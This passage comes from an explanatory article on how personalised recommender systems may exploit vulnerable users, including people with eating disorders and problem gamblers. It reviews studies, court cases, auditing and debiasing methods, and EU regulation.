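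But a feed that ignored other users could turn a modest difference in attention into a gap as large as the one in the study. Suppose dieting videos make up the same share of the feed each week as they did of the user's viewing time the week before. They start at 2% of the feed, and one woman watches each of them 1.5 times as long as she watches other videos. The odds that her next video is about dieting then rise by half every week. After four weeks, the odds are about five times as high, and dieting videos make up more than 9% of her feed. For someone who watches every video for the same length of time, the share stays at 2%.

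Interviews with users fit this second explanation at least as well. In *'Falling down the rabbit hole'*, Parnell, Hunt and colleagues (2025) analysed interviews with 17 young women in Britain who had experienced an eating disorder or disordered eating. Many described watching one unhelpful video and then getting more and more of them, and feeling a strong urge to watch them even when they knew it would do them no good. One woman had pressed "not interested" and felt that the feed was working against her.

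People can't see which calculation produced a recommendation, though, so interviews can't rule out transfer. The two processes probably work together, with the system using other people's records to choose what to try and the user's own response to choose how much of it to keep. Many participants had also been using TikTok for some time before the one-month study began, so their feeds could already reflect earlier searches, follows and viewing.

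*Tick‐Tock, the Time Has Come*, a review of research on TikTok and eating disorders, suggests collecting data from new users to see how the app's recommendations change as it receives their responses. If new users with an eating disorder got more dieting videos than other new users before either group had watched, searched for or followed anything about food or bodies, their own history with such videos couldn't be the reason. Researchers would still need to allow for age, sex and location, which a platform may have from the start.

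### Recovery videos and pro-anorexia videos in the same feeds

Griffiths, Martyn and colleagues (2026), in *Blurring the Boundaries*, used donated records to study which subjects occur together in the videos TikTok delivered to 42 people with eating disorders. They classified the videos by hashtag, using software that also caught the deliberate misspellings users add to get past TikTok's filters. People who received more recovery videos also received more videos promoting eating disorders. The rank correlation between the two counts was 0.91, or 0.81 after adjusting for the total number of videos each person had seen.

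Videos for people trying to recover and videos for people trying to stay ill serve opposite aims, but the same people may stop to watch both. Because the two subjects share an audience but little else, they seem to offer a test that separates collaborative filtering from content matching. Griffiths and colleagues call the connection "algorithmic linkage" and cite earlier research on Pinterest, where viewing posts about recovery led to recommendations of harmful ones.

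Recovery videos and videos that promote eating disorders also resemble each other. When the researchers examined 250 popular posts with recovery hashtags, half contained elements that promote eating disorders, such as comparisons of weight or images of very thin bodies. About a quarter of the relevant videos in the donated records carried both kinds of hashtag, though the main analysis left those out. Software that only matched images and captions could therefore also lead users from one kind of video to the other.

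The correlation also comes from comparing different people, some of whom may simply have watched far more content of every kind about eating disorders. It doesn't show that a recovery video led to a harmful one in any individual feed. Parnell and colleagues' interviewees did describe that sequence, but from memory.

### Evidence of harm

A feed full of dieting videos exploits a person only if it works through a weakness and against their interests. The evidence that such feeds do this is suggestive. According to the review by Griffiths, Hondrogiannis and Brittain, young women in several experiments were less satisfied with their bodies after watching pro-anorexia, dieting or appearance videos from TikTok. People with eating disorders also compared their appearance with what they saw on TikTok much more often than healthy people did. A healthy viewer and a patient may therefore watch the same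 clip for the same length of time but be affected differently.

Nobody has shown that these effects accumulate. One study in the review followed 229 Belgian girls for about nine months and found no significant effect of TikTok use on body image, or of body image on TikTok use, but it was too small to detect a modest effect. Another followed 252 female students for nine weeks. Those who began with more disordered eating later engaged more with videos about restricting food, and both disordered eating and engagement increased over time, but the analysis couldn't distinguish changes within a person from differences between people. *Blurring the Boundaries* found no association between seeing more recovery videos and symptom severity, but its sample was also too small to rule out moderate effects.

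Some users also get something they value. Loughborough University's *New research shows social media algorithms can both harm and help people* describes interviews with 31 British adults with a current or past eating disorder. They had looked for support with recovery and mental wellbeing, but reported being drawn into cycles of videos about weight loss and beauty. Some felt bombarded with advertisements for diets and fitness after engaging with material about eating disorders. Removing everything connected with the illness would also remove the support.

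### Meta's internal research

Companies can link what users see to how they feel without asking anyone to donate data. In October 2025, Reuters reported on an internal study by Meta, which owns Instagram. Its researchers had asked 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–24 school year how often Instagram made them feel bad about their bodies, and then examined what those teenagers saw over three months. Content that Meta calls "eating disorder adjacent" made up 10.5% of what was seen by the 223 who often felt bad, compared with 3.3% for the others.

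The same 223 teenagers saw more of other troubling material, including content about risky behaviour, cruelty and suffering. This material made up 27% of what they saw, compared with 13.6% for their peers. Meta's researchers wrote that they couldn't tell whether the material made teenagers feel bad or teenagers who felt bad looked for it. Meta told Reuters that the research was evidence of its commitment to understanding young people's experiences, and pointed to recent changes meant to limit what teenagers see.

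The gap is about threefold, close to what Griffiths and colleagues found for everyday videos about appearance, dieting and exercise, but on another platform and in a group that researchers had not selected for illness. This similarity makes it less likely that either result is a quirk of one sample, but it doesn't show whether the gap comes from other users' data or from each user's own history. Meta could test that more easily than any outsider, because it can rerun its models with other users' data removed.

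In November 2025, Reuters reported on further internal documents, this time about fraudulent advertising. According to those documents, users who clicked on a scam advertisement were likely to see more, because Meta's advertising system tries to match advertisements to people's interests. The company had projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. It banned suspected fraudsters only when its software was at least 95% certain, and charged advertisers more if it suspected them with less certainty.

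Meta replied that the documents gave a selective and distorted picture, and that the 10% estimate was rough and included many legitimate advertisements. It also said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by more than half over 18 months.

The weakness is easier to identify with scams than with dieting videos. Few people want to be defrauded, so a system that treats a click on a scam as a sign of interest is probably working against the person who clicked. But the reported effect starts with the user's own click. Other people's records would matter when the system chooses which further scams to show, because it can compare who clicked on what, but the published accounts do not describe that step. A click is also not always a sign of gullibility, since some people click out of curiosity and lose nothing.

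An older leak suggests that Facebook was interested in users' passing emotional states. Strümke and colleagues describe a confidential Facebook document, reported by *The Australian* in 2017, about models that identified when users as young as 14 felt "worthless", "insecure" or "defeated". The document also outlined moments when young people might need a boost in confidence. Facebook said at the time that it didn't offer tools for targeting people by their emotional state. The document is evidence that the company thought it could detect such states, but not that an advertiser ever used them.

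### A problem gambler in the High Court

In *RTM v Bonne Terre*, an English case decided in January 2025, a recovering gambling addict sued the companies behind Sky Betting and Gaming, a large online bookmaker. The bookmaker had profiled him using data from cookies and other records, and sent him personalised marketing while he was gambling compulsively.

The High Court judge, Mrs Justice Collins Rice, ruled in his favour. She found that his addiction had impaired his control over the decision to accept cookies and marketing, so his apparent agreement was not valid consent. Without that consent, the company had no lawful basis for the marketing or the profiling behind it. This is a trial judge's view of what consent requires, and an appeal on that question would concern the law rather than what the company had done with his data.

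The case shows that ordinary marketing software can reach problem gamblers without anyone deciding to pursue them. The software treats frequent deposits and heavy betting as signs of a keen customer, but studies by Auer and Griffiths and by Heirene and colleagues found that the same behaviour was among the best predictors of gambling problems.

The court's ruling is much weaker evidence of transfer. The court had to decide whether the company could lawfully use this man's data, which did not require working out whether each offer reflected his own betting or the responses of similar customers. Its ruling on consent also does not measure how much he would have lost without the marketing.

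### The addiction trials

The first of several thousand US lawsuits over social media addiction came to trial in 2026. In Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M. said that using YouTube from the age of six and Instagram from the age of nine had led to compulsive use, depression and distress about her body. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial. On 25 March, the jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, negligent and awarded her $6 million in total, with Meta responsible for 70%. Both companies disputed the verdict.

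American law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so her lawyers focused on how the companies designed their products. They pointed to feeds that never end, videos that play automatically, notifications, beauty filters and the software that recommends what to watch. The jury had to decide whether the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in harming her, but did not have to decide how much of the harm each feature caused.

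How the harm divides among the features matters here because most of them are the same for everyone. An endless feed and an automatic next video need no information about the person, so if they caused most of the harm, the case was mainly about universal exploits. Recommendation is the only listed feature that could have used what held other girls' attention to hold hers. A jury could reach the same verdict whether recommendation caused most of the harm or very little.

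The effects of automatic play and recommendations are also hard to separate because each depends on the other. Automatic play holds people longer if the next video suits them, and a good recommendation does less if they have to look for it. To divide the harm between them, someone would have to test each feature separately, for example by giving some users an endless feed of popular videos and others a personalized feed that stops after 20 videos. The companies can run that experiment, but a court can only examine what happened to one plaintiff who had both features.

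## Detecting and limiting the use of vulnerabilities

Inspecting the model itself might show whether a recommender treats vulnerable people differently in general. Strümke and colleagues propose four questions for inspectors to ask about one vulnerability at a time, such as low impulse control.

### Four questions for an inspection

Inspectors would start by asking whether the training data contain enough information about the vulnerability. A model can't add information to its data, so it can't react to manic episodes if nothing in the data changes when one begins. But the information can be indirect. For example, depression often disturbs sleep, which partly shows up in a log of when someone opens an app. Even Facebook Likes contain some information about drug use and personality, so inspectors will rarely be able to clear a large platform at this step.

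Inspectors can next check whether the model treats vulnerable people differently. Suppose a game's recommender selects which players see an offer to buy upgrades, and inspectors have impulse-control test results for 1,000 players. The figures in this table are invented.

| Players | Low impulse control, shown the offer | Others, shown the offer |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy players | 75 of 150 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
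| Light players | 5 of 50 (10%) | 60 of 600 (10%) |
| All players | 80 of 200 (40%) | 160 of 800 (20%) |

The recommender picks players with low impulse control twice as often. The 20-point gap is more than five times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Strümke and colleagues would conclude that the recommender is probably exploiting low impulse control.

However, among people who play equally heavily, the two groups get the same treatment. If people play for hours because they can't stop, playing time is how the weakness appears in the data, so the company couldn't defend itself by arguing that its software responds only to playing time. The scores can't show whether that is why people play for hours, or whether anyone regretted buying.

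Inspectors who lack test results could train a second model to detect low impulse control, then check how often the recommender picks the people this model flags.

Inspectors would also ask whether the model represents the vulnerability internally. They would run the records of people with and without low impulse control through the network, collect the numbers it computes along the way, and test whether those numbers separate the two groups. A network can carry information that has no effect on its output, so Strümke and colleagues go too far when they take a clear separation in the later layers as a sign that the model uses the information. A better test would be to alter those numbers and see whether the recommendations change.

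Software can estimate which inputs affect the predictions most, and a psychologist can judge whether those inputs are tied to the vulnerability. This works for an input such as "deposits after midnight", but in collaborative filtering the inputs are mostly individual items, and a psychologist could easily miss a link as obscure as the one between curly fries and intelligence.

### The labels that testing needs

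Most of these tests require data that label real people as vulnerable. Strümke and colleagues consider such data too risky to create, store or use, and suggest generating synthetic data from psychological descriptions instead. But synthetic data would contain only the patterns psychologists already know, so the tests would miss any others the recommender had learned.

The detector raises the same problem, because training it requires diagnoses and anyone who obtained it could use it to find victims. Strümke and colleagues still think it is riskier to leave platforms with models that can identify vulnerable people, whether by accident or in secret. They don't settle who should be trusted with a detector.

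Volunteers can partly solve this problem. People with eating disorders have donated their TikTok records, and customers of betting sites have answered questionnaires about gambling problems. But such groups can be small. If software picked about 30% of people, a comparison of 42 patients with 49 healthy people would need a gap of at least about 27 percentage points between the groups to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Volunteers also can't give researchers access to a company's model. Strümke and colleagues point out that only regulators can demand such access.

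### Removing a trait from the embeddings

If inspectors find that embeddings reveal a vulnerability, engineers can try to remove it. In *Privacy and Fairness in Recommender Systems via Adversarial Training of User Representations*, Resheff, Elazar and colleagues (2018) did this with age and gender. They attached a second network, the adversary, which tried to predict these traits from each user's embedding. Training adjusted the embeddings to improve the recommendations and to make the adversary fail. *FedAU2* (2025), a more recent method of this kind, writes the goal as

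*min over the recommender, max over the adversary: L_rec − λ · L_adv*

*L_rec* is the recommender's error and *L_adv* is the adversary's. The constant *λ*, unrelated to the one in the factor model, sets how much accuracy the recommender may give up to hide the trait.

Resheff and colleagues also proved that there can be a conflict between hiding a trait and predicting well. For a response *v*, a prediction *v̂* and a trait *d*,

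*if I(v; v̂) > H(v | d), then I(v̂; d) > 0*

*H*(*v* | *d*) is the uncertainty about the response that remains once the trait is known, and *I* is the information two variables share. Suppose a response has one bit of uncertainty and knowing the trait would remove 0.6 bits. A prediction that contains more than 0.4 bits of information about the response must then also contain some information about the trait, because only 0.4 bits of the uncertainty are left once the trait is known.

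Resheff and colleagues' theorem that recommenders leak such traits applies only to very accurate ones, although they conclude that any meaningful recommender leaks them. If one user in 50 has a gambling problem, knowing which users have it removes at most 0.14 bits of uncertainty. For the theorem to apply, the prediction would therefore have to supply more than 0.86 of the one bit available, and no feed is nearly that accurate. The theorem thus doesn't rule out hiding a rare weakness with little loss of average accuracy.

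In practice, removal has been incomplete. Resheff and colleagues used film ratings from 6,040 people, 71.7% of them men. A classifier identified gender correctly 77.8% of the time from ordinary embeddings of 50 numbers per user. With 10 numbers per user and a strong adversary, accuracy fell to 71.7%, the same as always guessing "male". But with 50 numbers and the same adversary setting, it rose to 86%. *RAID* (2025), which proposes a different defence, notes that adversarial training is unstable, which might explain the increase.

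In *Unlearning Protected User Attributes in Recommendations with Adversarial Training* (2022), Ganhör, Penz and colleagues used a stricter test. After training, they froze the recommender and trained a new network, the attacker, to recover users' gender. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates for men and women, which is 0.5 for guessing. Adversarial training lowered it from 0.707 to 0.572 for films and from 0.717 to 0.609 for music, so some information about gender remained. *Post-Training Attribute Unlearning in Recommender Systems* (2024) reports a similar result for adversarial training, which lowered an attacker's balanced accuracy from 0.69 to 0.57.

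The adversary made recommendations only slightly worse. Ganhör and colleagues measured their quality by NDCG, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when the items a person likes are nearer the top of the list. On films, the model with the adversary scored 0.593, and an ordinary model trained for equally long scored 0.591. The best ordinary model, which had stopped training earlier, scored 0.621.

A trait is hard to remove because other factors correlate with it. Resheff and colleagues give the example of a model that has no record of gender but can partly infer it from recorded occupation. Similarly, training might remove the factor that most clearly reveals a gambling problem but leave late-night viewing, football highlights and videos about loans. Each is a weak clue, but a new attacker can combine them in ways the adversary did not use. In Ganhör and colleagues' tests, new attackers consistently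 did better than the adversary.

Removal also requires labels to train the adversary, so it doesn't work on a weakness that nobody has named. Even perfect removal would only stop the feed from treating gamblers differently. Gamblers would still get some betting clips if everyone does, and the feed couldn't use the trait to offer them help.

### Re-ranking for people in a crisis

A recommender that protects people in a crisis has to treat them differently on purpose. Díaz-Álvarez, Lara-Cabrera and colleagues (2026), in *First, do no harm*, propose this for people with suicidal thoughts. Their method, RankAid, adjusts the scores of an existing recommender before the user sees the list:

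*new score = max(0, relevance − α · v · ρ + β · v · τ)*

The user's vulnerability *v* ranges from 0 for a stable person to 1 for someone in extreme crisis. Each item has a risk *ρ* and a therapeutic value *τ*, also between 0 and 1. *α* sets the strength of the penalty, and *β* sets the strength of the reward.

The main experiment sets both strengths to 0.2. With those settings, a bleak film with a relevance of 0.80, a risk of 0.9 and a therapeutic value of 0.1 scores 0.80 for a stable person and 0.64 for someone in an extreme crisis. A comedy with a relevance of 0.55, a risk of 0.1 and a therapeutic value of 0.8 rises from 0.55 to 0.69, so it ranks above the bleak film for the person in crisis.

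Díaz-Álvarez and colleagues tested RankAid on MovieLens ratings. They used a language model to rate each film's risk and therapeutic value from its synopsis, which labelled 18% of the films harmful. They then raised the vulnerability *v* of every simulated user from 0 to 1. Harmful films fell from 9.2% of the top ten to none, and NDCG fell from 0.220 to 0.150, a loss of about 32% that the researchers call slight. Harmful films had already disappeared at *v* = 0.56, where NDCG was 0.162, so raising *v* further reduced accuracy without removing any more of them.

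The formula worked as designed in the experiment, but that was almost certain because the same model's ratings determined both the penalties and what counted as harmful. Nobody in the test was in a crisis. The model also rated *Toy Story* as highly therapeutic, but whether the film would help a suicidal person is a clinical question that can't be answered with film ratings. Facebook's earlier test of re-ranking did measure what real users saw, though it applied a fixed penalty.

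RankAid also assumes that another system supplies *v*. A platform using RankAid would therefore need a continuous estimate of each user's mental state, and Strümke and colleagues consider this kind of data too dangerous to collect. A company that set *α* below zero could use the same estimate to promote harmful material to the people it affects most.

### Limits built from "Not Interested" clicks

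Users can mark what they don't want without revealing why. De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, use such clicks to limit how much unwanted material a recommender shows. Their software predicts how likely a user is to press "Not Interested" on each video and removes videos above a threshold. It sets the threshold using a calibration group of *Q* users whose clicks it already has, so that

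*Q/(Q + 1) · R + 1/(Q + 1) ≤ α*

*R* is the average share of unwanted videos in the calibration group's lists after filtering, and *α* is the limit on that share. If future users resemble the calibration group, their expected share of unwanted videos stays within *α*, however poor the predictions are. Poor predictions only cause the software to remove more harmless videos. It replaces the removed videos with ones the user has already watched and not rejected.

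The guarantee covers only the average user, so a few people could still see a lot of what they don't want. It also depends on people pressing the button. On Kuaishou, the Chinese video platform that supplied the data, users press it for about 0.002% of videos, and a gambler on a binge may not want to.

A few people can also distort a limit on unwanted videos if it depends on everyone's clicks. *With a Little Help From My Friends* (De Toni, Consonni and colleagues, 2026) simulates coordinated groups that press "Not Interested" on harmless videos, which makes the limit stricter for everyone else. Suppose the limit is 2%, and 40 of the 4,000 people in the calibration group reject everything they see. They use up one percentage point of the limit, so the software has to keep unwanted videos below about 1% for the rest.

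As a result, ordinary users get less unwanted material but worse recommendations. A group of 1% of users lowered NDCG for the others by up to 20%, and in the worst cases those others had already seen about 80% of the videos recommended to them. The most damaging strategy was to reject the videos the software rated safest, because the software removes those last, but this requires access to the platform's internal scores. When 0.2% of users each rejected a tenth of what they saw, this strategy lowered NDCG by about 10%, compared with about 2% for rejecting the most-liked videos. The groups couldn't selectively suppress one kind of video, because the threshold ignores subject matter.

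Giving each user a separate threshold largely solved the problem, and it would also protect a vulnerable minority better than an average does. But the formula then uses only that person's record. Even if someone has rejected nothing, a limit of *α* requires 1/(*Q* + 1) ≤ *α*, where *Q* is the number of observations, so a 1% limit requires at least 99. For newcomers, De Toni and colleagues suggest borrowing the tolerances of people who behave similarly. This would use collaborative filtering as a safeguard, but with its usual weakness that people who behave alike may want different protection.

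### What users can do for themselves

TikTok and Instagram let users reset their recommendations. In a factor model, a reset amounts to discarding the user's embedding and keeping the item embeddings. If the newcomer in the fold-in example resets the feed and responds to the same two clips in the same way, the prediction for the fasting video is as high as before, because the reset doesn't change what the model learned from everyone else's records. Deleting one person's data from a model trained on millions of users would change it very little.

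A reset can still help someone whose interests have changed, because the system no longer weighs their new signals against years of old ones. It helps least when people still respond to what exploited them. Similarly, avoiding a topic on TikTok often did little for test accounts that later went back to it.

Skipping tempting videos has a downside too. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) analyses this as a game between users and a feed that maximises viewing time. In the model, users choose between tempting videos and more rewarding ones. They decide rationally whether to start a video, but impulse determines how long they watch. A user who skips the tempting videos teaches the feed what they want but gives up some enjoyment now.

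When other users' behaviour pushes the feed towards tempting videos, skipping is worthwhile only for a user who looks far enough ahead:

*horizon > r_b / (r_b − r_a)*

Here *r_b* is the value of a rewarding video to the user and *r_a* is the value of a tempting one. If these are 10 and 8, the user must care about roughly the next five recommendations to avoid watching whatever the feed offers. If they are 10 and 9.5, the user must care about roughly the next twenty.

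A button that takes a little effort to press makes this easier, because a user can signal disapproval without giving up every tempting video. If tempting videos hold the user twice as long as rewarding ones and pressing the button takes 1 unit of effort, the horizon in the first example falls from 5 to 3.5. This supports putting such buttons where people can see them, though Shirali's result is mathematical rather than experimental.

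The model fits procrastination better than addiction. If a betting video does more harm than good, *r_a* is negative, and the formula implies that even a very short-sighted user would skip it. The model assumes that the user's rational side controls whether to start, but a compulsive gambler may have lost that control.

Shirali's users act separately, though each can steer the feed more easily when many others want the same thing. Users can also coordinate. De Toni and colleagues cite a study of music recommendation in which fans who controlled as little as 0.01% of the training data made a neglected artist much more visible by reordering their playlists. People recovering from gambling could try something similar, for instance by training the model to associate betting clips with videos about quitting. Their opponents could use the same technique, and advertisers can pay for it.

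### Bans that name groups

European law already prohibits some of this. Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if they materially distort people's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban has applied since February 2025. The draft that Strümke and colleagues discussed covered only age and disability. The final text applies whether the distortion is the system's objective or its effect, so a company can't defend itself by saying it didn't intend the distortion.

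The cause of the vulnerability still has to be on the list. A severe gambling disorder might count as a disability and heavy debt as an economic situation. Loneliness after a break-up probably counts as neither, although a recommender can detect the resulting change in behaviour as easily as any other. A regulator would also have to show that the system exploited the listed vulnerability, which raises the same four questions and the same problem of missing labels.

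Current EU law assesses some commercial practices from the viewpoint of people who are vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November 2026, would partly move away from this list and replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the new test would add misfortunes or circumstances grave enough to impair a consumer's judgment. Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the test applies where the trader could reasonably have foreseen the vulnerability.

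Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the proposal's recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances. They also point out that it treats continued use of a service as a commercial decision, which would bring feeds that sell nothing to the user under consumer law. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, is more critical, arguing that a test that demands grave circumstances may exclude many of the people affected. Exhaustion, loneliness or money trouble can change how anyone responds, and companies infer such states from behaviour.

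The more specific rules still depend on the trader knowing who is vulnerable. The proposal would ban advertising based on profiling when a trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor, or when the profiling uses sensitive data such as health records. It would also ban harmful personalised prices for people whom the trader knows to be minors or vulnerable. Traders wouldn't have to process extra data to find out. A company whose model had found a profitable pattern that nobody had labelled as a vulnerability could therefore truthfully say it didn't know its customers were vulnerable. The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that this ban is missing from the article on advertising.

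### Rules on risks and effects

One response to this mismatch is to regulate what a system does, regardless of whom it affects. *Digital Fairness Act* (Albert, Sax and Helberger, 2026) traces manipulative and addictive design to engagement-based business models and to companies' advantages in power and information. A rule aimed at those causes doesn't need to list users' weaknesses.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, including serious harm to physical and mental wellbeing, and to adjust their recommenders where necessary. In July 2026, the Commission provisionally found that endless scrolling, automatic play, notifications and personalised recommendations on Facebook and Instagram may break the Act, according to Fakti's *EU proposes measures to tackle dependence on social media*. All of these features except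 personalised recommendations work the same way for everyone, so the Commission can act against them without identifying a vulnerable group.

The same Act requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling. In the factor model, this removes the user's embedding and leaves the item effects, so the feed can no longer show a user something because it exploited similar users, but it can still show whatever holds most people's attention. Because it needs no labels, this is the only remedy described here that works against patterns nobody has named. But users have to choose it. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* reports that Social Democrats in the European Parliament want unprofiled recommendations to be the default.

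The Digital Fairness Act also relies on users' choices, because it would mainly require an off switch for addictive features. The Commission considered requiring these features to be off by default but rejected the idea, partly because it would disrupt businesses and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal compares the likely result to cookie banners and notes that 58% of those who supported EU action on addictive design in the Commission's consultation wanted such features to be opt-in. Shirali's model also suggests that the users with the shortest horizons are the least likely to look for a switch.

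The proposed Digital Fairness Act is not yet law. In December 2026, Kennedy van der Laan's *European Commission Publishes Proposal For The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reported that the proposal still had to go through the EU's legislative procedure. Its rules would apply only 12 months after entering into force.

Rules on effects are also slow to enforce. Domínguez de Olazábal observes that consumer law often already prohibits deceptive design, but that it spread anyway because regulators had to prove unfairness case by case. The proposal therefore includes a list of ten banned designs, such as fake notifications. A list works for designs that are visible on the screen, but users and regulators can't see there which pattern in other people's behaviour led to a recommendation. For that, regulators would need evidence of what personalization does to the people it affects most. Platforms' existing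 duty to assess risks gives regulators grounds to ask for an experiment that switches personalization off for randomly chosen users.
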